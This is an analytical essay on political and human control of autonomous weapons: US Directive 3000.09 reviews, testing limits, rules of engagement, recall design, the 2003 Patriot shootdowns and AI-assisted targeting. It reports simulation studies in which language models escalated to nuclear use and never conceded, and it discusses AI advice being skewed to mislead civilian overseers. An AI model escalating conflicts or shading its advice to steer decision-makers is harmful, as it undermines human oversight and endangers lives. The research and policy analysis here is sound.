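Even when ministers cannot review every target, a government can still decide which weapons to build and field. It usually has months or years to decide, and one approval may cover thousands of later attacks. The main American procedure for approving autonomous weapons is the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the current public text dates from January 2023.

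### Which weapons need the review

The Department of Defense excludes some systems from the directive, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

Four groups of weapons fall under the directive but skip the senior review:

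- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only what an operator has selected
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels

"Supervised" means that an operator can step in and stop the weapon. Patriot batteries and the Navy's close-in guns fall under the exemption for bases and crewed ships. An American version of the Harpy would need the review because it searches for radars to attack.

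The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels is broader than the one for crewed ships. A weapon that protects a crewed ship qualifies only if it intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the directive has no such condition for weapons that protect an uncrewed vessel. Both exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, a term that in American military usage probably includes a crewed patrol boat. Read literally, the directive would let the Navy put a gun on an uncrewed vessel near a disputed reef and let it fire on boats that attack the vessel, without a senior review. No senior civilian would have to examine the weapon's design. An operator would be watching, so the weapon would be under human control, but it could still start a fight between two navies.

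Whoever decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review must document the reasons before development and again before fielding. A working group of Pentagon officials gives advice if a service asks for it. But the directive does not require the officials who conduct senior reviews to check the decision.

### Who signs, and what they must find

Before formal development, three people must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The president nominates all of these officials and the Senate confirms them, so none is elected. All three must agree each time, which is the kind of shared decision Janowitz favoured. The vice chairman, a military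 officer, can therefore block a weapon that both civilians want unless a superior intervenes.

The first review comes fairly late. For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so reviewers may be reluctant to waste that work.

At that point they mostly examine plans. They must find that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement, and that the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or request operator input. They also check the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that tests have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, that operators have proper training, and that lawyers have finished their review.

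None of the required findings concerns how a rival would react to the weapon. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to attack. This does not include an intended attack that a rival mistakes for the start of a larger war. The working group is supposed to help the reviewers consider all relevant interests of the department, and an under secretary for policy would be a natural person to raise the danger of escalation, but no one is required to reach a conclusion about it.

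In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the senior review but not the separate requirements for testing and legal review. Because the deputy secretary is an appointed civilian, a waiver keeps the decision in civilian hands, but it lets one person do what normally takes three. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a provision for the NDAA that calls for written notice to the congressional defence committees, including the reasons, within 30 days of any waiver.

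### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive does not define its most important phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control. On this view, a person can exercise judgement before launch by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends an anti-radar drone to one valley for two hours may therefore meet the standard, even though nobody approves the particular radar it destroys.

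Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Campaigners generally prefer "meaningful human control", and object that nobody can tell when a weapon has fallen below an "appropriate" level. Defenders of "appropriate" reply that no single rule would suit both a ship's gun, which has seconds to stop a missile, and a drone that hunts tanks for hours. That is a good reason not to require a person's approval for every shot, but the Pentagon could write down what it considers appropriate for each class of weapon, such as the longest time a drone may search without new instructions. If publishing those limits would help an enemy, it could give them to Congress in secret.

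A clearer definition would improve human control but not necessarily political control, because the time and area limits must match the intentions of "commanders and operators". The president has influence mainly through the rules of engagement, which commanders must still obey.

### What testing can show

Tests are good at finding common faults and poor at ruling out rare ones. Suppose a drone makes an unintended attack with probability *p* in each independent trial. Its chance of passing *n* trials without one, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 percent when

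*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

If a weapon makes no errors in 300 trials, testers can be fairly confident only that its error rate is below about 1 percent. They would need about 3,000 error-free trials to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, at least one unintended attack would be more likely than not over 1,000 encounters with a rival's forces.

Simulations can run thousands of trials overnight, but a simulated enemy does only what its programmers thought of. The directive rightly calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries" who use realistic countermeasures. It also calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than minimizing the risk, while the weapon still does its job. Like the Harpy's match setting, the acceptable level is partly a political choice, and here appointed civilians and one officer make it.

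The director of operational test and evaluation, a Senate-confirmed civilian, sets standards for these tests and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. The Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the tests, so the cut may not reduce the number of tests, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to judge whether they were hard enough.

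### The rewrite and the missing record

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, wrote in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the 2023 text was the first major update since 2012. Breaking Defense reported that the new version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added the working group and a flowchart, but imposed no major new limits on development.

A bigger change to the directive may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive and ordered a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The memorandum also shows how an elected leader can control approvals without signing any of them, by having the rules rewritten.

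The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. Those aims conflict if a slow test is the only way to find a fault. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how a faster process would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He warned that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get American forces expelled from the country where it happened. He gives no example of anyone trying this, but an enemy would have an obvious motive.

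The effect of a rewrite is hard to judge because little is known about how the existing review works. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In early 2023 an official said that no system had yet been required to undergo the review, according to Breaking Defense. Later that year the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether it had reviewed any weapon under the new text. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the department was still saying little about how it applied the directive. There also seems to be no public count of waivers.

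A decade without a known review has several possible explanations. The United States may have built almost nothing that needed one, or the relevant weapons may be secret. Developers may also have kept operators in charge of target selection to avoid the paperwork, in which case the requirement restrained them even though no review took place. The same incentive would have a worse effect if it led a developer to call a weapon semi-autonomous by interpreting "specific target group" broadly, as in Tan's example of the drones and the scattered tanks.

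Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that some Pentagon projects did not adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. The projects reviewed included target recognition. The finding is worrying because the directive makes consistency with the department's AI principles a condition of approval, but it does not show that any of these projects needed or evaded a senior review.

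### New commands and managers

While the directive's update is pending, Hegseth has been reorganising the people who buy and use uncrewed weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 he ordered the department to create a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. As the job title suggests, the manager answers to the department's leadership without having to go through one of the services. There is also a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, led by a three-star general. Gallego addressed a copy of his letter to the general through US Special Operations Command.

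The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be more powerful. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component to work with it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its four-star commander would presumably take orders from the president through the secretary, as other combatant commanders do. For now, a civilian chief executive, Owen West, and a Navy SEAL, Max Strasiser, are planning the command and report directly to Hegseth. Vincent reports that they aim for an initial capability by October 1, 2027.

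Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". If these resemble the powers of Special Operations Command, it could buy equipment and train people as well as fight. Putting buying and fighting under one commander should get useful drones to troops faster, but the same commander would want the weapon, pay for it and use it. The three reviewers would be a more important check, because the commander would not have to convince a separate service first.

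None of the new bodies has a vote in the senior review under the 2023 text. They would be applicants or work with applicants. The directive currently lists the civilian heads of the services, the Special Operations commander and the directors of defence agencies as applicants, so the Pentagon would have to add the new command or have it apply through someone else.

Hegseth is also trying to speed up ordinary purchases. A November 2026 memo is meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons defend bases and are probably exempt from the senior review, so the review is unlikely to have caused much of the delay.

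### Britain, France and Australia

Britain, France and Australia belong to a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, that obliges them to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States has not ratified the treaty but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. These reviews cover only whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can still provoke a rival. The three countries differ more in their standards for human involvement.

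| | Standard | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that find and attack targets | Officials and officers; ministers decide on the largest projects |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; partial autonomy within limits that commanders set | The armed forces minister decides on major programmes |
| Australia | Controls at each stage, from design and legal review to use | A cabinet committee decides on the largest projects; ministers or officials decide on others |

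The 2022 British standard allows either live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so it leaves about as much room for autonomy as the American one. The French position is less strict than it sounds, because in 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules beyond the framework its commanders gave it. A Harpy does not do that, so it would probably count as partially autonomous. Australia told the Geneva talks in 2019 that it relies on many controls over a weapon's life, which makes any one approval less decisive.

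Britain, Australia and France do not appear to have a published rule that an elected politician must approve every autonomous weapon. British and Australian ministers normally sit in parliament, so an elected politician approves the biggest projects. French ministers cannot sit in parliament while in office, and some have never won an election, though the National Assembly can bring down the government.

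Cost is a poor guide to which weapons a minister should review. Suppose a cabinet committee examines every project above 100 million dollars. A new supply ship would qualify, but 5,000 attack drones at 10,000 dollars each would not, although the drones are far more likely to start a fight. A rule requiring a minister to review every weapon above a certain level of autonomy would cover the drones. It would also be practical, since there are far fewer new weapons to review than targets to approve. The minister would depend on the same technical staff as an under secretary does, and might sign without understanding much. But voters would at least know whom to blame, and the minister could concentrate on a few policy questions, such as which kinds of target the weapon may attack.

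### After approval

Reviewers have real power over a weapon's design. They can insist that a drone recognise only certain targets, stop after a set time, or let operators switch it off. They know much less about how the weapon will be used, perhaps ten years later by a different government against an enemy they did not expect. Under the directive, an American approval does not expire, so a new president inherits the weapons that a predecessor's appointees accepted.

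Engineers can also update software faster than testers can test it. Suppose testers can run 30 live trials a day and want to rule out an error rate above 0.1 percent, which takes 3,000 trials without an error. They need 100 days, so if engineers update the software every 30 days, the testers never finish testing one version before the next arrives. They can reuse some earlier results when an update changes only a map display, but retraining an image classifier may alter how it responds to almost anything. Updates may well become more frequent. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect in September 2026, though the guidance is not specific to weapons.

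Under the directive, changes made after the first operational tests require further testing to make sure that safety features still work. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. This allows urgent repairs, but the directive does not specify how large a difference must be to count as substantial, and small changes can add up. If a drone's library starts with 40 types of radar and engineers add two a month, it will contain 64 after a year, though no single update looked important. The directive requires comparison with the approved weapon rather than last month's version, but this helps only if someone tracks the accumulated changes.

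Reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. But quick reprogramming makes it easier to introduce bad behaviour, by mistake or on purpose, so such a weapon needs strict control over who may change it.

Changing a setting can alter a weapon's behaviour without any new software. Regional commanders must use a weapon consistently with its approval, so reviewers could approve a range of settings along with the design. They might require an anti-radar drone to find at least a 90 percent match before it attacks, and have engineers lock out lower settings while letting commanders choose higher ones. But a 90 percent threshold might be safe over an empty desert and dangerous near a radar that warns of nuclear attack, and the reviewers cannot know in advance where a commander will send the drone.

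## Setting limits on an operation and being able to stop it

Because approval comes long before use, somebody has to set tighter limits for each operation and be able to call the weapon back. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out, the person who switches on an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

### From a political aim to a machine's settings

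Suppose a president wants to stop an enemy's fast boats from attacking tankers in a strait, without drawing the neutral state on the far shore into the war. Drones cannot act on that goal directly, so officials and lawyers turn it into rules of engagement, a commander turns the rules into orders, and operators or engineers turn the orders into the drones' settings.

According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, the rules should convey national policy to commanders who may be unable to reach their superiors, and should keep American forces from provoking an opponent into acting in self-defence. For the strait, the rule might be that forces may attack the enemy's fast boats outside neutral waters. This wording already leaves out the president's reason. If the neutral state's navy starts to sail alongside the enemy's boats, the rule as written still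 permits the attack, although an officer who knew the reason would probably ask before firing.

The American standing rules require permission from the president, the secretary of defense or a combatant commander for some operations, tactics and weapons. Commanders may generally use everything else without asking, unless a superior restricts its use. Much of the text is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether autonomous weapons need permission. Deveraux (2026) identifies the use of lethal autonomous weapons in operations as a gap in Pentagon policy, so a commander may well be free to use any that have passed their review.

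The standing rules of engagement never limit a unit's right to defend itself, and they let it respond to "hostile intent", the threat of imminent force. A sailor judges intent from how a boat behaves, but a drone needs a measurable substitute, such as whether a boat is approaching a tanker at more than 30 knots, and a smuggler running for harbour might meet that test too. Drones can more easily apply a declaration that a whole force is hostile, which lets units attack its members on sight. Only certain authorities can make that declaration, which helps political control, but a government that wants its drones to work well may be tempted to make it early.

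The commander's orders set further limits. An admiral whose job is to protect tankers will probably extend the patrol area to the edge of neutral waters, though the president might have preferred a wide margin. The settings come next, shown here with invented values.

| Setting | Value for the strait | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A box that ends at neutral waters | A boat crosses the line after the drone fires |
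| Duration | Six hours | The governments agree on a ceasefire in the third hour |
| Target type | Boats that match a stored profile | The neutral coastguard uses the same model |
| Excluded targets | Tankers, ferries and hospital ships | A new ferry is missing from the library |
| Loss of contact | Continue the patrol | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Recall | Return on a coded signal | The signal doesn't arrive |

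Area and duration depend on each other. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched everywhere the ship could have gone since launch. If a ship moves at speed *v* for time *t*, that area is π(*vt*)². At 30 knots, the area is about 177 square nautical miles after 15 minutes and 707 after 30. Doubling the time therefore quadruples the area in which the missile may encounter the wrong ship.

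*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021), by former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, describes this missile and LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly 70 miles and hunt for missile launchers across 62 square miles. LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have allowed operator input, but it would have raised the weapon's cost and given the enemy something to attack. Directive 3000.09 at first required only a time limit. The 2023 version added a geographic limit (Scharre, 2023).

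### Weapons control status

Air defence crews already work under a simple set of limits called weapons control status. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an essay from a publication of the conservative Claremont Institute, defines the three levels:

- *Weapons hold* allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- *Weapons tight* allows fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
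- *Weapons free* allows fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unidentified targets. Suppose 200 boats pass through the strait, 10 of them hostile. The drones correctly identify 90 percent of each group and can't classify the rest. Under weapons tight, they attack 9 hostile boats and no others. Under weapons free, they also attack the 20 boats they couldn't classify, 19 of which are harmless, assuming that boats identified as neutral are treated as friendly.

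The essay argues that commanders can govern autonomous weapons in the same way. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, where there is little civilian traffic and warships are easy to recognise, a commander could reasonably choose free or tight. In central Tehran, the right status would be hold, so a person would have to authorise each attack. Military doctrine would allow the looser levels only where it is easy to tell enemies from everyone else. The public already trusts commanders to set these levels for weapons with human crews, and each setting would be a named decision that a specific person is responsible for.

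This is a sensible way to organise human control, but how easily a target can be identified is a poor guide to the political danger of attacking it. A Chinese destroyer is easy to recognise, and sinking it could start or widen a war between nuclear powers. The three levels also don't specify how long a drone may search for targets or what it does when it loses contact. They work differently for a machine, too, because a gunner under weapons free has permission to fire and may still decide not to, while a drone attacks whatever meets its criteria unless somebody has programmed it to hold back.

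In American air defence, officers set these levels. According to the Army's manual *FM 3-01* (2020), an area air defense commander establishes a theatre's air defence rules of engagement and the measures for controlling weapons. When an air battle intensifies, the authority to engage may pass down as far as the leaders of small missile teams. That makes sense against incoming aircraft, but for drones that search for targets, it would move the decision to engage further from politicians just as the danger of a wider war increased.

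Civilian leaders could keep the politically dangerous settings under their own control without choosing the status every hour. The standing rules already let the president and the secretary require their own permission for particular weapons and tactics. Besides attacks on targets connected with nuclear forces, they could require it before commanders set drones near a nuclear rival to "weapons free" or let patrols continue for more than a certain time without contact. Within those limits, commanders could tighten or loosen the status as they saw fit.

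Commanders have a serious objection to limits set in the capital, because they see the weather, the jamming and the enemy's latest tactics, and a limit that looked prudent from a distance may get sailors killed. This is a reason to keep the reserved list short and to have someone in the capital who can answer them quickly. If the list were long, officers would probably look for exceptions, as they did when they classified strikes in Somalia as defensive.

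### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive for periods when people can't usefully supervise a weapon, whether because events move too fast, because they move so slowly that attention fades, or because one person has too many drones to follow. The directive is a military counterpart to the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments doctors may use once the patient can no longer decide.

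Before a mission, a commander rehearses situations the weapon might meet with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In these rehearsals, they slow down a fast engagement until people can examine each choice, and speed up a long, uneventful patrol. The commander then signs a document that describes the weapon, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It also covers legal duties, safety procedures, who is responsible for what, and the records the weapon must keep for later review.

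Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine have failed to produce the results that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that patient and doctor discussed. Wars are hardly more predictable, so limits set in advance on a weapon could fail for the same reason. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a machine to the functions they can foresee, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. The second point is less reassuring for a government, which may change its own mind during a patrol.

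Devitt borrows another idea from medicine, that a patient's consent may be invalid if the doctor left out important facts. In the same way, a commander with incomplete information about a weapon cannot properly take responsibility for it. This applies to politicians too, so a minister who approves a six-hour patrol without being told what the drones do after losing contact has not really approved that behaviour.

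In Devitt's scheme the commander signs the directive, so it secures human control. It could also support political control if a minister signed the outer limits and the commander signed the rest. This would fit the process in Australia, Devitt's case study, where the government approves the decision to deploy and the detailed targeting permissions and operating parameters come later.

### A ceasefire that the drones don't hear about

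Suppose the drones in the strait start their patrol with permission to attack for six hours. At hour 2 they lose contact with headquarters. At hour 2.5 the two governments agree on a ceasefire, but the recall signal doesn't get through. The period in which the drones may still attack is

expiry of permission − time of ceasefire = 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 hours.

Suppose instead that permission lasts one hour and headquarters renews it every hour. The last renewal arrives at hour 2, just before the link fails, and expires at hour 3. The drones may therefore attack for half an hour after the ceasefire begins at hour 2.5. If they find targets at random times, once every five hours on average, the chance of at least one attack during the ceasefire is about 10 percent, compared with about 50 percent under the six-hour permission.

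The Department of Defense has a principle that people should be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. This does not cover a drone that sinks an enemy boat four hours into an operation, as its commander intended at the start. Engineers want a way to stop weapons that malfunction, but politicians also need to be able to stop those that are working as intended.

Hourly renewal lets an enemy disarm the drones by jamming the link, as does requiring a code from the capital before each attack. If there is no ceasefire and the jamming starts at hour 2, the drones stop attacking at hour 3, and the enemy can send its boats at the tankers. Drones with the six-hour permission would have kept attacking until hour 6. Short permissions can also make a crisis less stable. The enemy has a reason to start jamming early, and the president's commanders, who know that the strait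 will be undefended within the hour, have a reason to bomb the jammers at once. Short permissions are less risky for a government with crewed warships nearby than for one that relies on the drones alone.

The drones could lose their permissions in stages. After an hour without contact, they might drop to weapons hold and defend only the tankers they are escorting, or fly home. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had a related rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft could not pick new targets after communications failed. The rule didn't cover autonomous weapons, which militaries often want because they can work without a link.

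Backup links also help. *FM 3-01* recommends planning four methods of communication and making sure the backups don't depend on the first. If each method fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four fail together only 0.16 percent of the time. But an enemy that jams several at once would make total failure much more likely.

It also matters who sends the renewal. If a program sends it automatically whenever the link works, nobody is deciding whether the operation should continue. If a duty officer sends it, the operation is under human control. It is also under political control, even if the president doesn't approve each hourly renewal, provided the officer has orders to stop renewing as soon as the capital announces a ceasefire.

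Work argues in the CNAS paper against requiring that people be able to deactivate every weapon at every stage. One American bomb releases 40 small submunitions that each find an armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. He fears that such a rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians. The argument is convincing for that bomb, since no ceasefire order could arrive between release and impact. It is much weaker for a drone that patrols for six hours, because an order could arrive during the patrol.

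### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All these arrangements assume that the people giving orders know how the weapon will respond. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews twice shot down friendly aircraft, partly because they did not know what their system would do.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, though the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The jet's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the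 United States, so the Patriot crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both airmen.

American commanders then added a safeguard, which Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, describes in *Patriot Wars*. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its missile hit a US Navy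 F-18 and killed the pilot.

In the second shootdown, the officer had formal control and a safeguard designed to give him more of it, but he didn't realise that his order would make the system fire. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies military operations, questions the widespread belief that human control of the trigger solves the risks of autonomy. Hawley adds that the Pentagon had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and that in practice a "warm body" at the console was often enough.

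The setting was also wrong for that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, too rare for ordinary testing to rule out. A civilian official could have asked before the war how many friendly aircraft would be in the sky for every Iraqi missile, even without being able to find the fault in the software.

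After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' fire, forbade them to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

Elected officials were involved mainly after the Tornado was lost. Almost 14 months later, in May 2004, Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, gave Parliament the inquiry's findings. He was answering for the deaths of British airmen, but no British minister had authority over the American battery's settings.

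### What a civilian leader can set and check

A civilian leader can realistically set limits that can be stated in a sentence and remain in place for days. In the strait, these would be the outer edge of the patrol area, the longest time a drone may search for targets, the targets it must never attack and what it does when it loses contact. Officials can check most of these limits by inspecting the settings before launch and the flight records afterwards, without understanding how an image classifier works.

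Limiting the type of target is harder. A president can restrict the drones to enemy fast boats, but the drones rely on software that the president can't judge to tell those boats from the neutral coastguard's. Officials can instead ask for rehearsals of the kind Devitt proposes, which would let them see what the drones do when a coastguard boat of the same model as the enemy's speeds towards a tanker, and compare that with what the president wanted.

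Commanders should decide on self-defence, routes, numbers of drones, the timing of attacks and, within the outer limits, the control status, because officials in the capital can't keep up with these decisions. Commanders should also be free to make any setting stricter. The American standing rules require them to notify the secretary of defense when they further restrict rules that the secretary has approved. It would be at least as useful for them to notify the secretary when they move the drones to weapons free.

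Leaders can't guarantee that a recall will work, but they can test it by ordering one without warning during an ordinary patrol and counting how many drones turn back. If 57 out of 60 do so within five minutes, the president knows that a ceasefire could leave about three armed drones still searching for targets, possibly until their permission expires.

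## What officials know: AI advice, targeting systems and the information gap

Leaders who set an operation's limits and can recall the weapons still depend on other people, and increasingly on software, for information about what they are attacking. If they can't judge that information, their authority may not give them real control. In a hypothetical case, a defence minister must approve a list of 1,000 targets, 20 of which are mistakes. If the minister can't tell which ones are mistakes and removes 100 targets at random, those will include, on average, 2 mistakes and 98 valid targets. Vetoing targets this way does so little good that most ministers would approve the whole list.

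### How AI widens the gap

Officers have always known more about their forces than the civilians who supervise them. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published by War on the Rocks, the political scientist Risa Brooks argues that AI will widen this gap. Political appointees will need technical training to oversee the military effectively. They will also have trouble testing an officer's argument that rests on a program whose output is hard to explain.

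Good advice may become harder to accept too. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move so strange that its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Brooks expects that civilian leaders who get an equally baffling military recommendation may discount it or consult an AI system of their own. But strange advice is easier to judge in Go than in war, because a game ends within hours and everyone can see who won. If a president follows such advice and a war spreads, nobody can find out whether the alternative would have been worse.

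Brooks also thinks AI could create new opportunities for what Feaver calls shirking, because officers could use the technology as cover for promoting a policy they already prefer. Civilians may suspect this even when officers are honest. She concludes that trust between the two groups will matter more. That is probably right, though being able to check the advice would be much better than having to trust it. Her article is a forecast and gives no case in which officers have used AI this way. She also thinks AI could improve military advice by helping people understand complex situations and offsetting their biases.

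### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes human judgement more important because it makes prediction easier. By prediction they mean filling in missing information from existing data. An official's decision also requires judgement about which outcomes matter and how much, which has to come from people and their institutions because software can't supply it.

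Suppose a planning program compares two responses to attacks on tankers. It scores each one as

military gain − *w* × chance of a wider war,

where *w* is how much the government wants to avoid a wider war. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Military gain | Chance of a wider war | Score if *w* = 100 | Score if *w* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the missile sites | 80 | 20% | 60 | 20 |
| Escort the tankers | 50 | 5% | 45 | 35 |

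Bombing ranks first whenever *w*, the weight on a wider war, is below 200. An officer who favours bombing can leave *w* at 100 and present the result as the computer's recommendation without changing any facts. If a contractor chose *w*, the officer may not know its value. A president can deal with this without understanding the program by asking how much that weight would have to change before the other option ranked first.

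That question is harder to answer for a language model, which has no single weight to inspect. Its advice depends on its training and on the wording of the request, so officials would have to reword the request and see how the advice changes.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI succeeds partly because companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems, and laws that everyone follows, all of which are much scarcer in war. Lindsay was sceptical about military AI in general, and joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away. AI helped select targets on a large scale in 2026, which undermines that scepticism more than it does the argument that AI depends on the institutions around it.

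### Experiments on advice and escalation

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on how far people rely on AI. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a person or an AI system. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. This automation bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge.

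A short briefing on AI might therefore make a sceptical minister overconfident. This is only a guess, because the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not teach anyone. Its participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake if they misidentified an aircraft.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the decisions of 214 national security experts with those of teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, made choices that were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that the people it was simulating were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. Those models are long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

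In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in to its opponent, and at most they reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

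The 95 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a real government with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons. The 21 games involved only three models, so they are not 21 independent observations. The games also had no real consequences, and no human leader was there to question the models' reasoning. The effect of the deadline is more useful to an official, because it suggests that a staff officer could get more warlike advice by adding a time limit to the question. AI companies replace their models every few months, so officials would need to repeat such tests on the version their staff use.

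### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. American officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

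Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav. Human control of this kind does not ensure civilian control, because an officer can approve every strike without the president or the defense secretary knowing how the targets got onto the list.

One thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether such targets are legitimate. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

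This fits the distinction between prediction and judgement. Maven could help find targets, but somebody still had to judge whether bombing them would make Iran stop fighting. Civilian officials are especially tempted to rely on a count of targets struck because it is easy to understand and rises every day. The war might have gone the same way without Maven, though, since the United States has struggled before to turn superior firepower into victory.

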